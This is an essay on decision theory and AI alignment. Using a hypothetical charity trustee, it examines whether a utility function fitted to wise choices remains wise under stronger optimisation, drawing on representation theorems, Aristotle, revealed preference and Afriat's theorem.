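# Whether a utility function that fits wise choices stays wise when it is maximised harder

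## A wise agent, a function that fits its choices, and what optimising harder means

A utility function assigns a number to each thing an agent might choose, with higher numbers for the things the agent prefers. Economists and decision theorists use such functions to describe choice. If a person picks tea over coffee and coffee over water, any function that ranks the three drinks in that order describes her choices, whether or not she has ever thought in numbers. Representation theorems show that such a function exists as long as her choices are consistent in certain ways.

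Once someone has written the function down, a machine can maximise it, and may search much further than the person ever did. Engineers who train AI systems on human judgments do roughly this. Even if the person was wise, the machine's choices may not be, because the function was fitted to the choices she made, and optimising it harder leads to choices she never faced.

### The trustee and her record

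A hypothetical trustee has spent twelve years dividing a charitable fund of £10 million a year among a children's clinic, a literacy programme and a wetland restoration project. Several times a year she settles or revises the split, usually by choosing from about five divisions that her staff have drawn up. To choose, she reads the accounts, visits the projects and recalls which directors kept their promises. Before making a grant that she cannot take back, such as a gift of land, she rings two or three people who know the field better than she does. Her colleagues think her judgment is the best they have.

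The set of options in one such decision is a *menu*. Suppose her office has kept sixty menus, each with the division she picked; that is the *choice record*. An analyst now looks for a function $u$ that *rationalises* the record, which means that every division she picked gets the top score on its own menu. If $M_i$ is the $i$-th menu and $c_i$ her choice from it, the condition is

$$c_i \in \arg\max_{a \in M_i} u(a) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

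The *argmax* of a function is the option at which its value is highest, or the set of such options if several tie. A function that meets the condition on some collection of menus is a *utility representation* of her choices on those menus. The analyst can find one without knowing why she chose as she did.

The machine takes $u$ and a new menu and returns the argmax. This makes $u$ a *proxy*, the function the machine maximises in place of the true value, which is how much good the division does. *Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once someone optimises it. Suppose the well-run charities in the record happened to file long annual reports, so $u$ rewards length. Length went along with quality while the trustee made the choices, but once charities learn that the machine gives more money for longer reports, they write longer ones, and length becomes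 a weaker sign of quality.

Optimisation often starts from existing behaviour. A policy is a rule that gives each option a probability in each situation, and the *reference policy* is the one from which optimisation starts, often an imitation of the wise agent. *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far a new policy $P$ has moved from a reference $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \ln \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

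It is zero when the two agree and grows as $P$ puts weight on options that $Q$ rarely picks. It is infinite if $P$ can pick something to which $Q$ gives no probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

### What makes her wise

The oldest account of practical wisdom that fits the trustee is in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle describes it as the capacity to deliberate well about what makes for a good life in general, not just about health or strength. It depends on knowing particulars. A man who knows that light meat is wholesome, but not which meats are light, will do a patient less good than a man who knows only that chicken is wholesome. Aristotle thinks the young can be good mathematicians but not practically wise, because learning particulars takes years of experience. The trustee's memory of which directors kept their promises is this kind of knowledge, and a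 function fitted to columns of figures could easily miss it.

Aristotle separates practical wisdom from cleverness, which is the ability to hit whatever target one has set. He calls cleverness in the service of a bad end "mere smartness". The wise person still needs cleverness, but *virtue*, meaning good character, supplies the right target. *Reason in Action in Aristotle* reads this part of the text as an argument that the wise person must be not only a good deliberator but also cunning enough to carry an action through. On that reading, stronger optimisation does not in itself conflict with wisdom. A machine that maximises $u$ would be very clever at running the fund, but $u$ may not supply the right target.

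Aristotle gives a reason for the doubt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics*, he denies that any ethical theory can offer a decision procedure, because circumstances vary too much for a set of rules, however complicated, to settle every practical problem. He does hold that some acts, such as theft and murder, are always wrong. His standard is the good person, whom he calls the "norm and measure" of what is noble and pleasant. This doesn't rule out a utility representation, since a function can be as irregular as the choices it describes. But Aristotle also complains that a student of medicine learns nothing from the advice to prescribe whatever a competent doctor would prescribe. A record of the trustee's choices has a little of the same defect, because it lists what she did in sixty cases but leaves out the standard she used.

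*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) describes wisdom as a set of strategies for intractable problems, meaning those that analytic techniques such as optimisation cannot solve. A problem can be intractable because the values at stake share no common scale, because nobody can list the possible outcomes, because the situation lies far outside experience, or because finding the best answer would take an impossible amount of computation. The trustee faces at least the first three difficulties, and has, for example, no common scale for comparing restored hectares with children learning to read.

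On this account, people cope by using *object-level strategies*, which produce candidate answers. Many of these are rules of thumb, which can conflict. For example, "back the people you trust" may favour the clinic while "don't put everything in one place" favours the wetlands. So a wise person also needs *metacognition*, the monitoring and control of her own thinking. She uses it to find the information a strategy needs, choose between conflicting strategies, and check whether the outcome is plausible. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because the colleague knows more about one patient's history. The trustee's telephone calls before an irreversible grant are another example. Aristotle also observed that we call in others on important questions because we distrust our own ability to decide.

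A function can fit the trustee's choices even if she did not optimise anything when she made them. The project is therefore not hopeless from the start, even though it would have a machine optimise exactly where, by the definition of intractability, optimisation does not work. The definition does imply that the machine reaches its answers by a different route from hers, and the route matters in both accounts of wisdom. Aristotle observes that someone can arrive at the right act through a false premise, and he refuses to call this good deliberation. Johnson and colleagues similarly argue that an AI trained by scoring its outputs and ignoring its reasoning would often reproduce a wise human's decisions without being wise itself.

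One can grant all that and still ask the narrower question of whether the machine's *choices* remain as wise as hers. A donor to the fund mostly cares about this. How the machine reaches its choices matters indirectly, because two choosers who agree on sixty menus for different reasons may disagree on the sixty-first.

### Four ways to optimise harder

"Harder" can mean at least four things. They tend to arrive together, and they do different things to the trustee's fund.

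The machine may have more options to choose from than the trustee did. Her staff gave her about five ways to divide the money. If money moves in steps of £100,000, there are 5,151 ways to divide £10 million between three causes, and more than four trillion ways to divide it between ten. The machine can consider all of them, including divisions the staff would not have proposed, such as giving everything to the wetlands.

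The machine may instead search the same menu better. Suppose that all 5,151 divisions were open to the trustee from the beginning, but she never looked at most of them. She started from last year's split, moved some money around and stopped when the result seemed right, whereas the machine scores every division and takes the top one. Whether this counts as better search or a larger menu depends on which options the analyst recorded as the menu. If the record lists five options, her choice is evidence that she preferred one division to four others, but if it lists all 5,151, the analyst credits her with 5,150 comparisons, nearly all of which she never made.

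The machine may also choose with less randomness, even if the menu and the function stay the same. Suppose the trustee has faced nearly the same pair of options ten times, a new ward for the clinic or a second literacy centre, and has picked the ward seven times. A common model makes the probability of an option proportional to $e^{\beta u(a)}$, where $\beta$ is the *inverse temperature*, the number that sets how strongly behaviour favours higher-valued options. If $\beta = 1$ reproduces her seven in ten, then the machine picks the ward about 98.6 per cent of the time at $\beta = 5$, and always picks it as $\beta$ goes to infinity. In that limit, the KL divergence from her behaviour to the machine's is only $\ln(1/0.7)$, about 0.36 nats, yet the machine never picks the literacy centre. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether her other three choices were mistakes or her way of giving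 each cause a turn.

Finally, the machine may face a new environment or have better information. A flood might wrecks the district, or a type of applicant might appear that did not exist during the trustee's twelve years. Such cases are *off-distribution*, outside the kinds of situations and options that the record covers. Or the district might stay the same while the machine receives audited patient numbers that the trustee never saw. Whether the audit can improve the choice depends on what $u$ takes as its input. If $u$ scores results (patients treated, children who can read), the audit changes the machine's estimate of which division produces which results, and the choice can improve. If $u$ scores divisions only by how the money is split, the audit cannot change the choice.

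A trustee can change in most of these ways too. With a research assistant and a quiet month, she would examine more divisions and make fewer mistakes. But she can also revise her view of what she is trying to achieve as she searches, which the machine may not be able to do.

### What she would do and what she would approve

There are two natural ways to test whether the optimiser's choices are still wise. The optimiser passes the *fidelity test* if it does what the wise agent would do, and the *endorsement test* if the wise agent, fully informed, would approve of what it does.

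A fidelity test and an endorsement test can give opposite results. In *Against mimicry*, an essay about machines that copy their users, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a person stacking blocks. She succeeds in 95 per cent of trials, taking about three seconds, and the pile collapses in the rest. A robot can stack the blocks only slowly, in ten seconds, but it can knock them over almost exactly as she does. By many natural measures, the best imitation is then a robot that fails every time. If we treat the two kinds of collapse as identical, a robot that always fails has a KL divergence of $\ln 20$, about 3 nats, from the human. A robot that ever stacks slowly does something she never does, so its divergence is infinite. Yet she wants slow, successful stacking, so it passes the endorsement test easily even though it fails a strict fidelity test.

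A defender of fidelity can reply that the test should be what she would do *with the robot's arm*. Christiano considers a version in which the user operates the machine by remote control. The reply works for the blocks, but it replaces her observed behaviour with a guess about how she would behave under different limits.

The trustee's case is similar. She receives four hundred applications, has time to read sixty, and funds the best clinic among those. The machine reads all four hundred and funds a better clinic whose application she would never have opened. If she compared the two applications, she would approve of the machine's choice at once. But if she tends to misread budgets in a foreign currency and turns down good projects as a result, a machine that faithfully follows her pattern of choices turns them down too, and she would object on learning why.

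The value of matching her choices closely therefore depends partly on how much of her conduct results from limited resources. Johnson and colleagues suggest that human metacognition serves largely to economise scarce mental resources, so a wise AI with abundant computation might rationally put in far more effort and develop a different sort of wisdom. They also see reasons for human and AI wisdom to converge, since computation costs money and simple rules work well when information is incomplete.

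In a related debate, Robert Neal Johnson's *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational* (1997) defends the "example model", on which a person has reason to do what she would be motivated to do if she were rational. Michael Smith prefers an "advice model", on which she has reason to do what her rational self would advise. Suppose the trustee gives way to flattery. A perfectly rational version of her could safely dine with a charming applicant, but would advise the actual trustee to stay at home. Tubert's *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* sides with the advice model. The two models only partly parallel the two tests, because both models idealise the agent, while the fidelity test in its plain form takes her as she is.

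Endorsement looks like the better test for a machine that is supposed to outdo her, and I suspect it is what most people who would hand over the fund have in mind, but it is much harder to apply. *Good advice and rational action* (2000) objects to Smith that people have no access to what their fully rational selves would advise, and can take advice only from other people. Christiano's nearest practical substitute, in *Approval directed agents*, is a machine that estimates how highly an overseer would rate each action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. This limits the machine to moves the overseer can recognise as good, so in chess it would pass over a winning move that looks bad to him. Giving the overseer more time to think raises the limit, but Christiano worries that very long reflection might change the overseer's priorities, and is more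 comfortable with what someone would say after a few hours at a desk under normal conditions.

An analyst can easily check fidelity by holding back ten of the sixty menus and seeing whether the machine picks what the trustee picked. To check endorsement, someone has to bring her the machine's proposals and the files behind them, and give her an afternoon to review them.

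## What representation theorems guarantee about wise choices

Testing the machine on ten held-back menus shows whether it matches the trustee on those ten. Representation theorems prove a more general result, that her choices maximise some utility function as long as they are consistent. The theorems don't assume that her choices are wise, so a consistently cruel trustee has a utility function too.

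### Scoring an option by what it beats

Write $A \preceq B$ if the trustee finds $B$ at least as good as $A$. Write $A \prec B$, or "$B$ beats $A$", if she does not also find $A$ at least as good as $B$. Her preferences are *complete* if, for any two options, she finds at least one of them at least as good as the other. They are *transitive* if $A \preceq B$ and $B \preceq C$ together imply $A \preceq C$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the basic theorem for a finite set of options. A function $u$ with

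$$u(A) \le u(B) \iff A \preceq B$$

exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive.

One way to build the function is to score each option by the number of options it beats. Suppose the trustee ranks four divisions of the fund. She puts the one that favours the clinic first, ties the even split with the one that favours literacy, and puts the one that favours the wetlands last. The scores are then 3, 1, 1 and 0.

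This works in general. If $b$ is at least as good as $a$, then by transitivity $b$ beats everything that $a$ beats, so $u(b)$ is at least $u(a)$. If $b$ is not at least as good as $a$, then by completeness $a$ beats $b$. By transitivity, $a$ also beats everything that $b$ beats, so $u(a)$ is higher than $u(b)$ by at least one. The order of the scores therefore matches the order of the preferences. Conversely, preferences that match the order of numerical scores must be complete and transitive, because the order of numbers is complete and transitive.

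Only the order of the scores means anything. Scores of 100, 7, 7 and −2 would represent the same ranking, so averages of such scores are meaningless. The encyclopedia compares an even chance of options scored 2 and 4, which averages 3, with an even chance of options scored 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 doesn't change the ranking of the four options, but it reverses the order of the averages.

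The theorem starts from preferences, while the trustee's office has a record of choices. *Choice, Preferences and Utility* (Dean, 2015), a set of lecture notes for doctoral students, gives the two conditions that connect them. Under property α, an option chosen from a large menu is still chosen when other options are removed. Under property β, if two options tie for best on a small menu, adding options leaves either both or neither among the best. If someone observes choices from every possible menu, these two conditions hold exactly when the options chosen from each menu are the top-ranked ones under some complete and transitive ranking.

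With infinitely many options, completeness and transitivity do not always guarantee a utility function. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* notes that they do if the preferences are also continuous, which means roughly that a tiny change in an option never reverses a strict preference. That guarantee does not cover a person who gives one good absolute priority over another. If both goods come in continuous amounts, no standard utility function represents her preferences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences*, which credits the result to Debreu. A trustee who always puts children's lives before wetlands still has a utility function on the 5,151 divisions, because the set is finite.

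### Gambles and uncertain states

Most grants are risky, and a function that only orders options cannot weigh risks. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern solved this by starting from preferences over *lotteries*, which give each outcome a known probability. Their set of lotteries contains every mixture of its members. They assume completeness and transitivity and add two axioms:

- *Continuity*: if $A \preceq B \preceq C$, some gamble between $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.
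- *Independence*: if $A \preceq B$, then mixing both with the same chance of some third thing $C$ leaves the order unchanged.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function $u$ on outcomes such that the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility,

$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k\, u(O_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of outcome $O_k$. This $u$ is unique up to a positive linear transformation, which means that the analyst can choose the zero and the unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, and nothing else. Let getting nothing score 0 and a new ward score 1. If the trustee finds a certain literacy centre exactly as good as a three-in-four chance of the ward, the centre must score 0.75. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, points out that ratios of utility differences are the same in every such function, and that people use them to measure aversion to risk.

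The trustee rarely knows the probabilities. In 1954 Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences. In his theory an *act* assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and the agent ranks acts. His axioms include completeness, transitivity and the *sure-thing principle*, under which the choice between two acts doesn't depend on states where they have the same outcome. Others require that her ranking of outcomes doesn't depend on the state, that the size of a prize doesn't affect which event she would rather bet on, and that she isn't indifferent between everything. She must also be able to divide the states finely enough that changing an act's outcome in any one part wouldn't reverse a strict preference. An agent who meets the axioms ranks each act $f$ as if by its expected utility $\sum_i P(s_i)\, u(f(s_i))$, where the probability function $P$ is unique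 and the utility function $u$ is again unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

A wise person might not accept these axioms. Continuity implies that she would take some gamble between death and ten dollars, if death were improbable enough. Many people say they never would, although, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, they would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence runs into a case that Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s, in which someone draws one of a hundred tickets:

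| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Gamble 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Gamble 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer the second gamble to the first and the third to the fourth. The gambles in each pair differ only in the first two columns, where the first gamble matches the third and the second matches the fourth, so no utility function on money yields both preferences. People explain that leaving with nothing is worse when they could have had $2,400 for certain, and that reason is hard to call foolish. If the trustee thinks this way, an analyst who fits an expected-utility function to her choices will get some of them wrong, no matter how many he collects.

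### Complete functions and fitted ones

Suppose $u$ represents the trustee's choices on every menu she could ever face. Then, by definition, the option that maximises $u$ on any menu is the one she would choose from it. A machine that maximised $u$ over four trillion divisions would pick the division she would pick from the same menu. If she would make a mistake on so large a menu, the machine would copy it, so it could fail the endorsement test, but it cannot fail the fidelity test.

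But to build such a function, the analyst must already know every choice. Dean calculates that $n$ options give $2^n - 1$ non-empty menus, which is 31 for five options. For 5,151 divisions, the number has 1,551 digits. Dean adds that menus of two and three options are enough, but there are still nearly 23 billion of these. The trustee's office has records for only sixty menus.

An analyst needs fewer observations if he assumes that her preferences are complete and transitive. He can then sort the 5,151 divisions with about 56,000 pairwise comparisons, which at ten minutes each would take more than four years of full-time work. The ranking would identify her best division out of all 5,151, even though she had only compared two at a time. But this assumes that her choices from large menus agree with her choices from pairs, which the analyst has not checked.

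The stronger theorems require preferences over even more options. Two prizes are enough to make infinitely many lotteries. Savage's theorem requires preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including *constant acts*, which lead to the same outcome whatever happens. Thoma's example is an act that makes someone very happy even if the apocalypse comes tomorrow. Nobody can choose such an act, so it could not appear in any record of people's choices.

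In practice, the analyst fits a function to only some of her choices, and properties α and β no longer guarantee that a fit exists. Dean gives an example with three menus of two options each, in which someone picks $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$, and $z$ over $x$. No ranking fits these choices, yet α and β hold because they only restrict choices when one menu contains another, and none of these menus does. The analyst needs the recorded choices to contain no cycle in which each option is revealed to be at least as good as the next and at least one is revealed to be strictly better. Economists call this condition the generalised axiom of revealed preference, and Afriat's theorem applies a version of it to purchases at different prices.

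If the trustee's sixty choices satisfy this condition, the theorem guarantees only that some function fits them. If the sixty-first menu contains a division that was on none of the others, the analyst can score it above or below everything else and fit the record equally well. He can even give every option the same score. Each recorded choice then ties for the top of its menu, which is enough to count as rationalised, and Dean notes that universal indifference fits any choices. To learn anything, the analyst has to rule out most ties, which is also an assumption about the trustee.

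A machine with a complete utility function has no need to extrapolate, because the function already covers every option. If the function was only fitted to a sample of choices, the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will rank other options correctly.

### A utility function for anything at all

Some functions exist without any axioms. Take any chooser, and for each menu $M$ and option $a$ let

$$u(M, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the chooser picks } a \text{ from } M,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

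Maximising $u$ reproduces the chooser's behaviour exactly, whether the chooser is the trustee, a trustee who embezzles, or a stone that always "chooses" to stay where it is. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. The shopper may value an apple more than an orange, but a function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases explains it equally well. Unless we limit the form a utility function may take, we cannot tell from the purchases which is right. We can also use the logarithm of the probability that the trustee picks each option. This function exists for any chooser with definite probabilities, though it contains more information than a list of ones and noughts.

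The trivial function differs from the one in the ordinal theorem because its value depends on the menu. The theorem requires an option to keep the same score on every menu, so some patterns of choice have no utility function. If the score may depend on the menu, the date or the whole history, every pattern has one. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) gives the example of a trader who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. His preferences seem circular, but if the later apple may have a different value from the first, they need not be, and his choices maximise a utility function.

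If any function is allowed, a wise person's choices maximise some function, but the same is true of a stone's behaviour. This doesn't make her a maximiser, because a lookup table and a search can return the same answers even though only one of them searches. Nor does it follow that a stronger maximiser of the same function would be wiser. The trivial function, for example, assigns 1 to each recorded choice and 0 to everything else. On a menu outside the record, every option scores 0, so maximising harder cannot help a machine choose.

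Defenders of the argument can reply by considering only simple utility functions. If a short formula in patients treated and children taught fits all sixty of the trustee's choices, the analyst has learned something, because few patterns of choice fit a formula that short. Bales similarly suggests that advanced AI systems may tend to have simple utility functions, because these are easier to compute, and that this could help predict what the systems will do. But the prediction then comes from the assumption that the functions are simple, which needs its own evidence. The trustee may have simple aims, or she may have many aims that happen to look simple over sixty menus.

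### What the numbers stand for

Decision theorists disagree about whether a utility function measures anything in the agent's mind. Realists think it does. Bentham and Mill took utility to be pleasure and the absence of pain, and Richard Jeffrey, whose decision theory is the main rival to Savage's, took it to be degree of desire. Constructivists, as Thoma calls them, think utility is only a convenient way to describe preferences, and that the agent behaves *as if* she maximised it. Savage presented his theory this way, and the philosophers James Dreier and David Velleman defend the view. Constructivism implies that someone whose preferences break the axioms has no utilities.

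A similar disagreement concerns preferences. Many economists treat them as dispositions to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers treat them as judgments that explain choices, so a person can choose against her own preference.

The realist reading gives the machine a reason to go beyond the trustee's recorded choices. If she wants children to read and $u$ measures how much she wants it, a division she never saw already has a value to her, and finding one with a higher $u$ gets her more of what she wants. On the as-if reading, $u$ summarises her choices, and a higher score on an unfamiliar division is at most a prediction about what she would choose.

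No representation theorem shows that the realist reading is correct, or that the fitted function is the one a realist wants. Suppose the trustee prefers a guaranteed 100 operations to an even chance of 240 or none. She may care less about each further operation, or she may care equally about all of them and dislike gambling with patients. An expected-utility function fitted to her choices will have the same curve in both cases. If the machine uses that curve to share out a fixed number of operations between two towns, it will split them evenly, which makes sense only if she cares less about each further operation.

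Defenders say the theorems still matter because they justify a norm. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* says they provide the most compelling arguments that rational choices maximise expected utility, since they derive that principle from modest and plausible constraints. One argument for such constraints is the *money pump*, in which someone with circular preferences pays for a series of trades that leaves her with what she had at the start and less money. Some writers on AI have inferred that any sufficiently capable system will behave as an expected-utility maximiser, since otherwise others could exploit it.

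Bales rejects this inference. He finds that exploitation arguments exist for completeness, transitivity and independence, but not for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid even a tiny chance of disaster, which is odd but isn't a guaranteed loss. He also doubts that capable agents avoid every kind of exploitation. Company boards face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when no member's preferences are circular. Circular preferences lead to losses only if somebody notices them and can trade against them, and a perfectly consistent agent can still fall for a fraud. We also can't predict what a system will do just from learning that it maximises *some* expected utility, because of the trivial function. Bales allows that pressure to be capable may push systems closer to maximising, especially where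 exploitation is likely.

He argues that an agent whose preferences run in a circle might design a successor without the circle, but the successor must then lack one of the agent's own preferences, and will sometimes pay for an exchange that the agent thinks makes things worse. Likewise, an analyst who finds a circle in the trustee's record and removes it before fitting $u$ has overruled one of her judgments. The analyst may be right to do so, as the trustee may have been tired that day, but consistency doesn't determine which of the judgments in the circle to drop.

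### The guest who never takes the largest slice

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gave a well-known example of sensible choices that break property α. A guest likes cake but thinks it rude to take the largest slice. She takes a 100-gram slice when the only other slice is 150 grams, but takes the 150-gram slice when a 200-gram one is added. No function of the slice alone fits both choices, because the 100-gram slice would have to score higher than the 150-gram slice in the first choice and lower in the second. Her choices are *menu-dependent*, meaning that an option's value to her depends on what else is available.

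A short record can hide this. Suppose the analyst has seen her choose only from plates of three slices, always the same sizes, and a function that peaks at 150 grams fits every choice. Given a plate with slices of 100 and 150 grams, the machine takes the 150-gram slice, although she never takes the largest slice on a plate.

The usual repair is to redescribe the options. John Broome argues that an option's description should include any way the context changes how the agent sees it. For the guest, a 150-gram slice then counts as different options depending on whether it is the largest. A function that scores slices by weight, but puts any largest slice below all the others, now fits everything she does. The same repair works for the Allais paradox if "nothing, when I could have had $2,400 for certain" is a worse outcome than plain nothing.

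The repair has three problems. First, the function now depends on comparisons she could never face. On any one plate, a 150-gram slice either is the largest or isn't, so she cannot choose between "150 grams, and the largest" and "150 grams, and not the largest". If preferences are dispositions to choose, it is hard to see what completeness could mean for such pairs.

Second, if outcomes can be redescribed without limit, any choices satisfy the axioms, as the time-stamped apples showed. Thoma sets out three proposals for limiting redescription. Broome would count two outcomes as different only if a rational person could prefer one to the other. Philip Pettit would require that they differ in a quality the agent cares about, and Dreier that she sometimes actually prefers one to the other. Each proposal could keep the theorem from being trivial, but Broome's requires the analyst to judge which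 preferences are reasonable before constructing the utility function, and Pettit's requires knowing what the agent cares about beyond her preferences over outcomes. The analyst hoped to get such knowledge from the record of choices.

Another reply is that α and β were meant only for changes of menu that don't affect the agent's information about the options. If the trustee sees a fraudulent charity on her list, she may learn that her staff have stopped checking applications and refuse all the others, which nobody would call inconsistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that anyone can separate the cases the conditions cover from those they don't without using criteria of the same kind.

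The third problem appears when the utility function is maximised harder. Suppose the plate holds ten thousand slices whose weights differ by tiny amounts. The machine takes the second largest, which is only a crumb smaller than the largest, so it follows the analyst's rule but leaves the other guests almost nothing extra. The guest refused the largest slice for the sake of the others, and on an ordinary plate the analyst's rule also left them more. Anyone who knew her reason would have redescribed the options in terms of what is left for other people, but her choices from small plates fit both descriptions.

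### Values with no common scale

Completeness looks especially doubtful for the trustee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether an agent must be able to compare two more people becoming literate with two more people living to sixty, which is close to her choice between the literacy programme and the clinic. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a pair of options a *preferential gap* when the agent neither prefers one to the other nor finds them equally good. Their example is a choice between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a materially secure country without political freedom.

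A small improvement to one option can show whether two options are tied or there is a gap in the trustee's ranking. Suppose the trustee cannot rank a new ward against a new literacy centre. If the two were tied, adding one nurse to the ward would make it the better option, but the trustee may still be unable to rank them. No single utility function can represent this, because it would have to score the literacy centre level with the ward both with and without the nurse, and the ward must score higher with the nurse.

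Even with a gap, the analyst can still build a function that respects every preference she does have. Following Jeffrey, most decision theorists ask only that preferences be *coherently extendible*, meaning that one could fill in the gaps without breaking the other axioms. But there are usually many ways to fill them in, and a machine that maximises one of the resulting functions will treat an invented preference as if it were hers. It might fund literacy every time the ward and the centre compete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that AI systems might reliably promote one outcome over another before people have formed any preference between them.

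Economists can answer that the trustee has to spend the money, so her choices are complete whatever she thinks. But a utility function can represent those choices only if they are consistent, and someone with a gap in her preferences may well choose differently on different days. A second reply is that gaps make her exploitable. She could start with the ward and its nurse, swap them for the literacy centre because she doesn't prefer what she has, and later swap the centre for the ward without the nurse. Each swap seemed permissible, but together they leave her with the same ward and no nurse.

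Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer with a rule from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, that she should never accept an option worse than one she earlier turned down. She may then go from the first ward to the centre, but not on to the worse ward. They conclude that a rational agent need not behave like an expected-utility maximiser. Bales, however, suspects that the exploitation argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model behaviour. Thornley's rule also makes her choice depend on what she once held. If she had begun with the centre, she could take the worse ward without breaking the rule. To represent this with a single function, the analyst has to include her history in the description of the options, as he did for the polite guest.

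Completeness is easier to defend within a narrow task. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people will typically trade values off within one context even if they won't in general. The trustee may have no trouble ranking two ways to equip a ward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point to functions that return several numbers or an interval instead of a single score. These functions preserve the gaps in her ranking, but sometimes they leave no option best, and a machine that uses one then needs something other than the argmax to choose.

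### Wisdom without a rule book

In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), the philosopher John McDowell argues that nobody can codify what a virtuous person knows. However carefully someone writes the rules, applying them mechanically will seem wrong in some cases, and a virtuous person will see this without relying on a further rule. McDowell is developing Aristotle's doubt about decision procedures in ethics, and his claim seems to threaten the project of writing a wise person's judgment as a function.

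If McDowell's argument is right, it rules out a short representation of her choices that holds in new cases. It doesn't rule out a utility function, which can be as irregular as her choices, provided they are definite and consistent. With a finite set of options, the analyst could even write the function out as a table. A complete ranking of the 5,151 divisions takes about 56,000 bits, or seven kilobytes, to store. But that is her ranking in one set of circumstances. If twenty yes-or-no facts could each alter the ranking, such as whether a director has kept a promise or a river has flooded, the table grows to about seven gigabytes, and each further fact doubles it.

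A representation needs to be short to be useful, though. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that a full list of comparisons would take up enormous space and give little or no guidance in a new situation, and that utility functions are useful in practice because people usually design them to be compact. An analyst with sixty menus cannot fill in a seven-gigabyte table, so he has to assume that most of the facts don't matter, or that they matter in some regular way. McDowell claims that a case will eventually arise in which such an assumption is wrong.

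A defender can reply that a representation need not be a rule book or a table. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that large language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing, may approximate what people mean by words such as "helpful" and "honest", although the researchers would embed that knowledge in a more structured model of human thought. A function learned in this way could be far longer than any list of rules and still apply to new cases. McDowell's argument does not show that it must fail in any particular case. Whether it would choose as the trustee would in new cases depends on what it has learned. The representation theorems cannot settle this, because a function that chooses wrongly in new cases can still fit the same sixty choices.

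## How much a finite record of wise choices leaves undecided

An analyst who fits a function to the trustee's sixty choices can give any score he likes to a division that was on none of her menus. Economists who study shopping avoid this by assuming that people would rather have more of the goods they buy than less. One purchase is then evidence about every basket the shopper could have afforded, and the analyst can work out exactly which new choices would be inconsistent with the old ones.

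### Choices from a budget

Suppose the trustee also runs a small account that pays only for the clinic and the literacy programme. One unit of clinic work treats a hundred children, and one unit of literacy work teaches a hundred children to read. A *bundle* $(x, y)$ contains $x$ units of clinic work and $y$ units of literacy work, where $x$ and $y$ can be fractions. Her menu each year is every bundle she can afford. For three years a unit of either kind cost £100,000. Measured in hundreds of thousands of pounds, both prices were 1, and she had 10, 20 and then 30 to spend. She split the money evenly each year and bought $(5, 5)$, $(10, 10)$ and $(15, 15)$.

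A bundle the trustee buys is *revealed preferred* to every bundle that would have cost the same or less at that year's prices, and *strictly* revealed preferred to every bundle that would have cost less. For purchases, the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids any cycle of these relations that contains a strict one. Suppose that in the fourth year the price of literacy work rises to 4, and she has 40 to spend and buys $(0, 10)$. She could have bought $(5, 5)$ for 25, so $(0, 10)$ is strictly revealed preferred to $(5, 5)$. But in the first year both bundles cost 10 and she bought $(5, 5)$, so $(5, 5)$ is revealed preferred to $(0, 10)$. The two choices form a cycle and violate GARP.

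In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that GARP is the only restriction that maximising a utility function places on such purchases. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give a proof. If a record satisfies GARP, some function rationalises it that is continuous, strictly increasing and *concave*, which means that the benefit of extra units never rises as she buys more. The proof first finds a number $u_t$ and a positive number $\lambda_t$ for each year $t$. With $b_t$ for the bundle she bought and $p_t$ for the prices, these numbers must satisfy the *Afriat inequalities*:

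$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (b_s - b_t) \quad \text{for all years } s, t.$$

Here $u_t$ is her utility in year $t$, and $\lambda_t$ is what one more unit of money was worth to her that year. The inequality limits how much better another year's bundle can be, given how much more it would have cost at the prices of year $t$. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) describes this as fitting the data to the conditions that hold at an optimum. A computer can find the numbers by linear programming, and the function is then

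$$U(b) = \min_t \big[\, u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (b - b_t) \,\big].$$

$U$ fits her choices because nothing she could have afforded in year $t$ scores higher than $b_t$, the bundle she bought. Any bundle she could have afforded cost no more than $b_t$, so the term for that year is at most $u_t$. $U$ is the smallest of the terms, so it is also at most $u_t$, and the inequalities make $U(b_t)$ exactly $u_t$.

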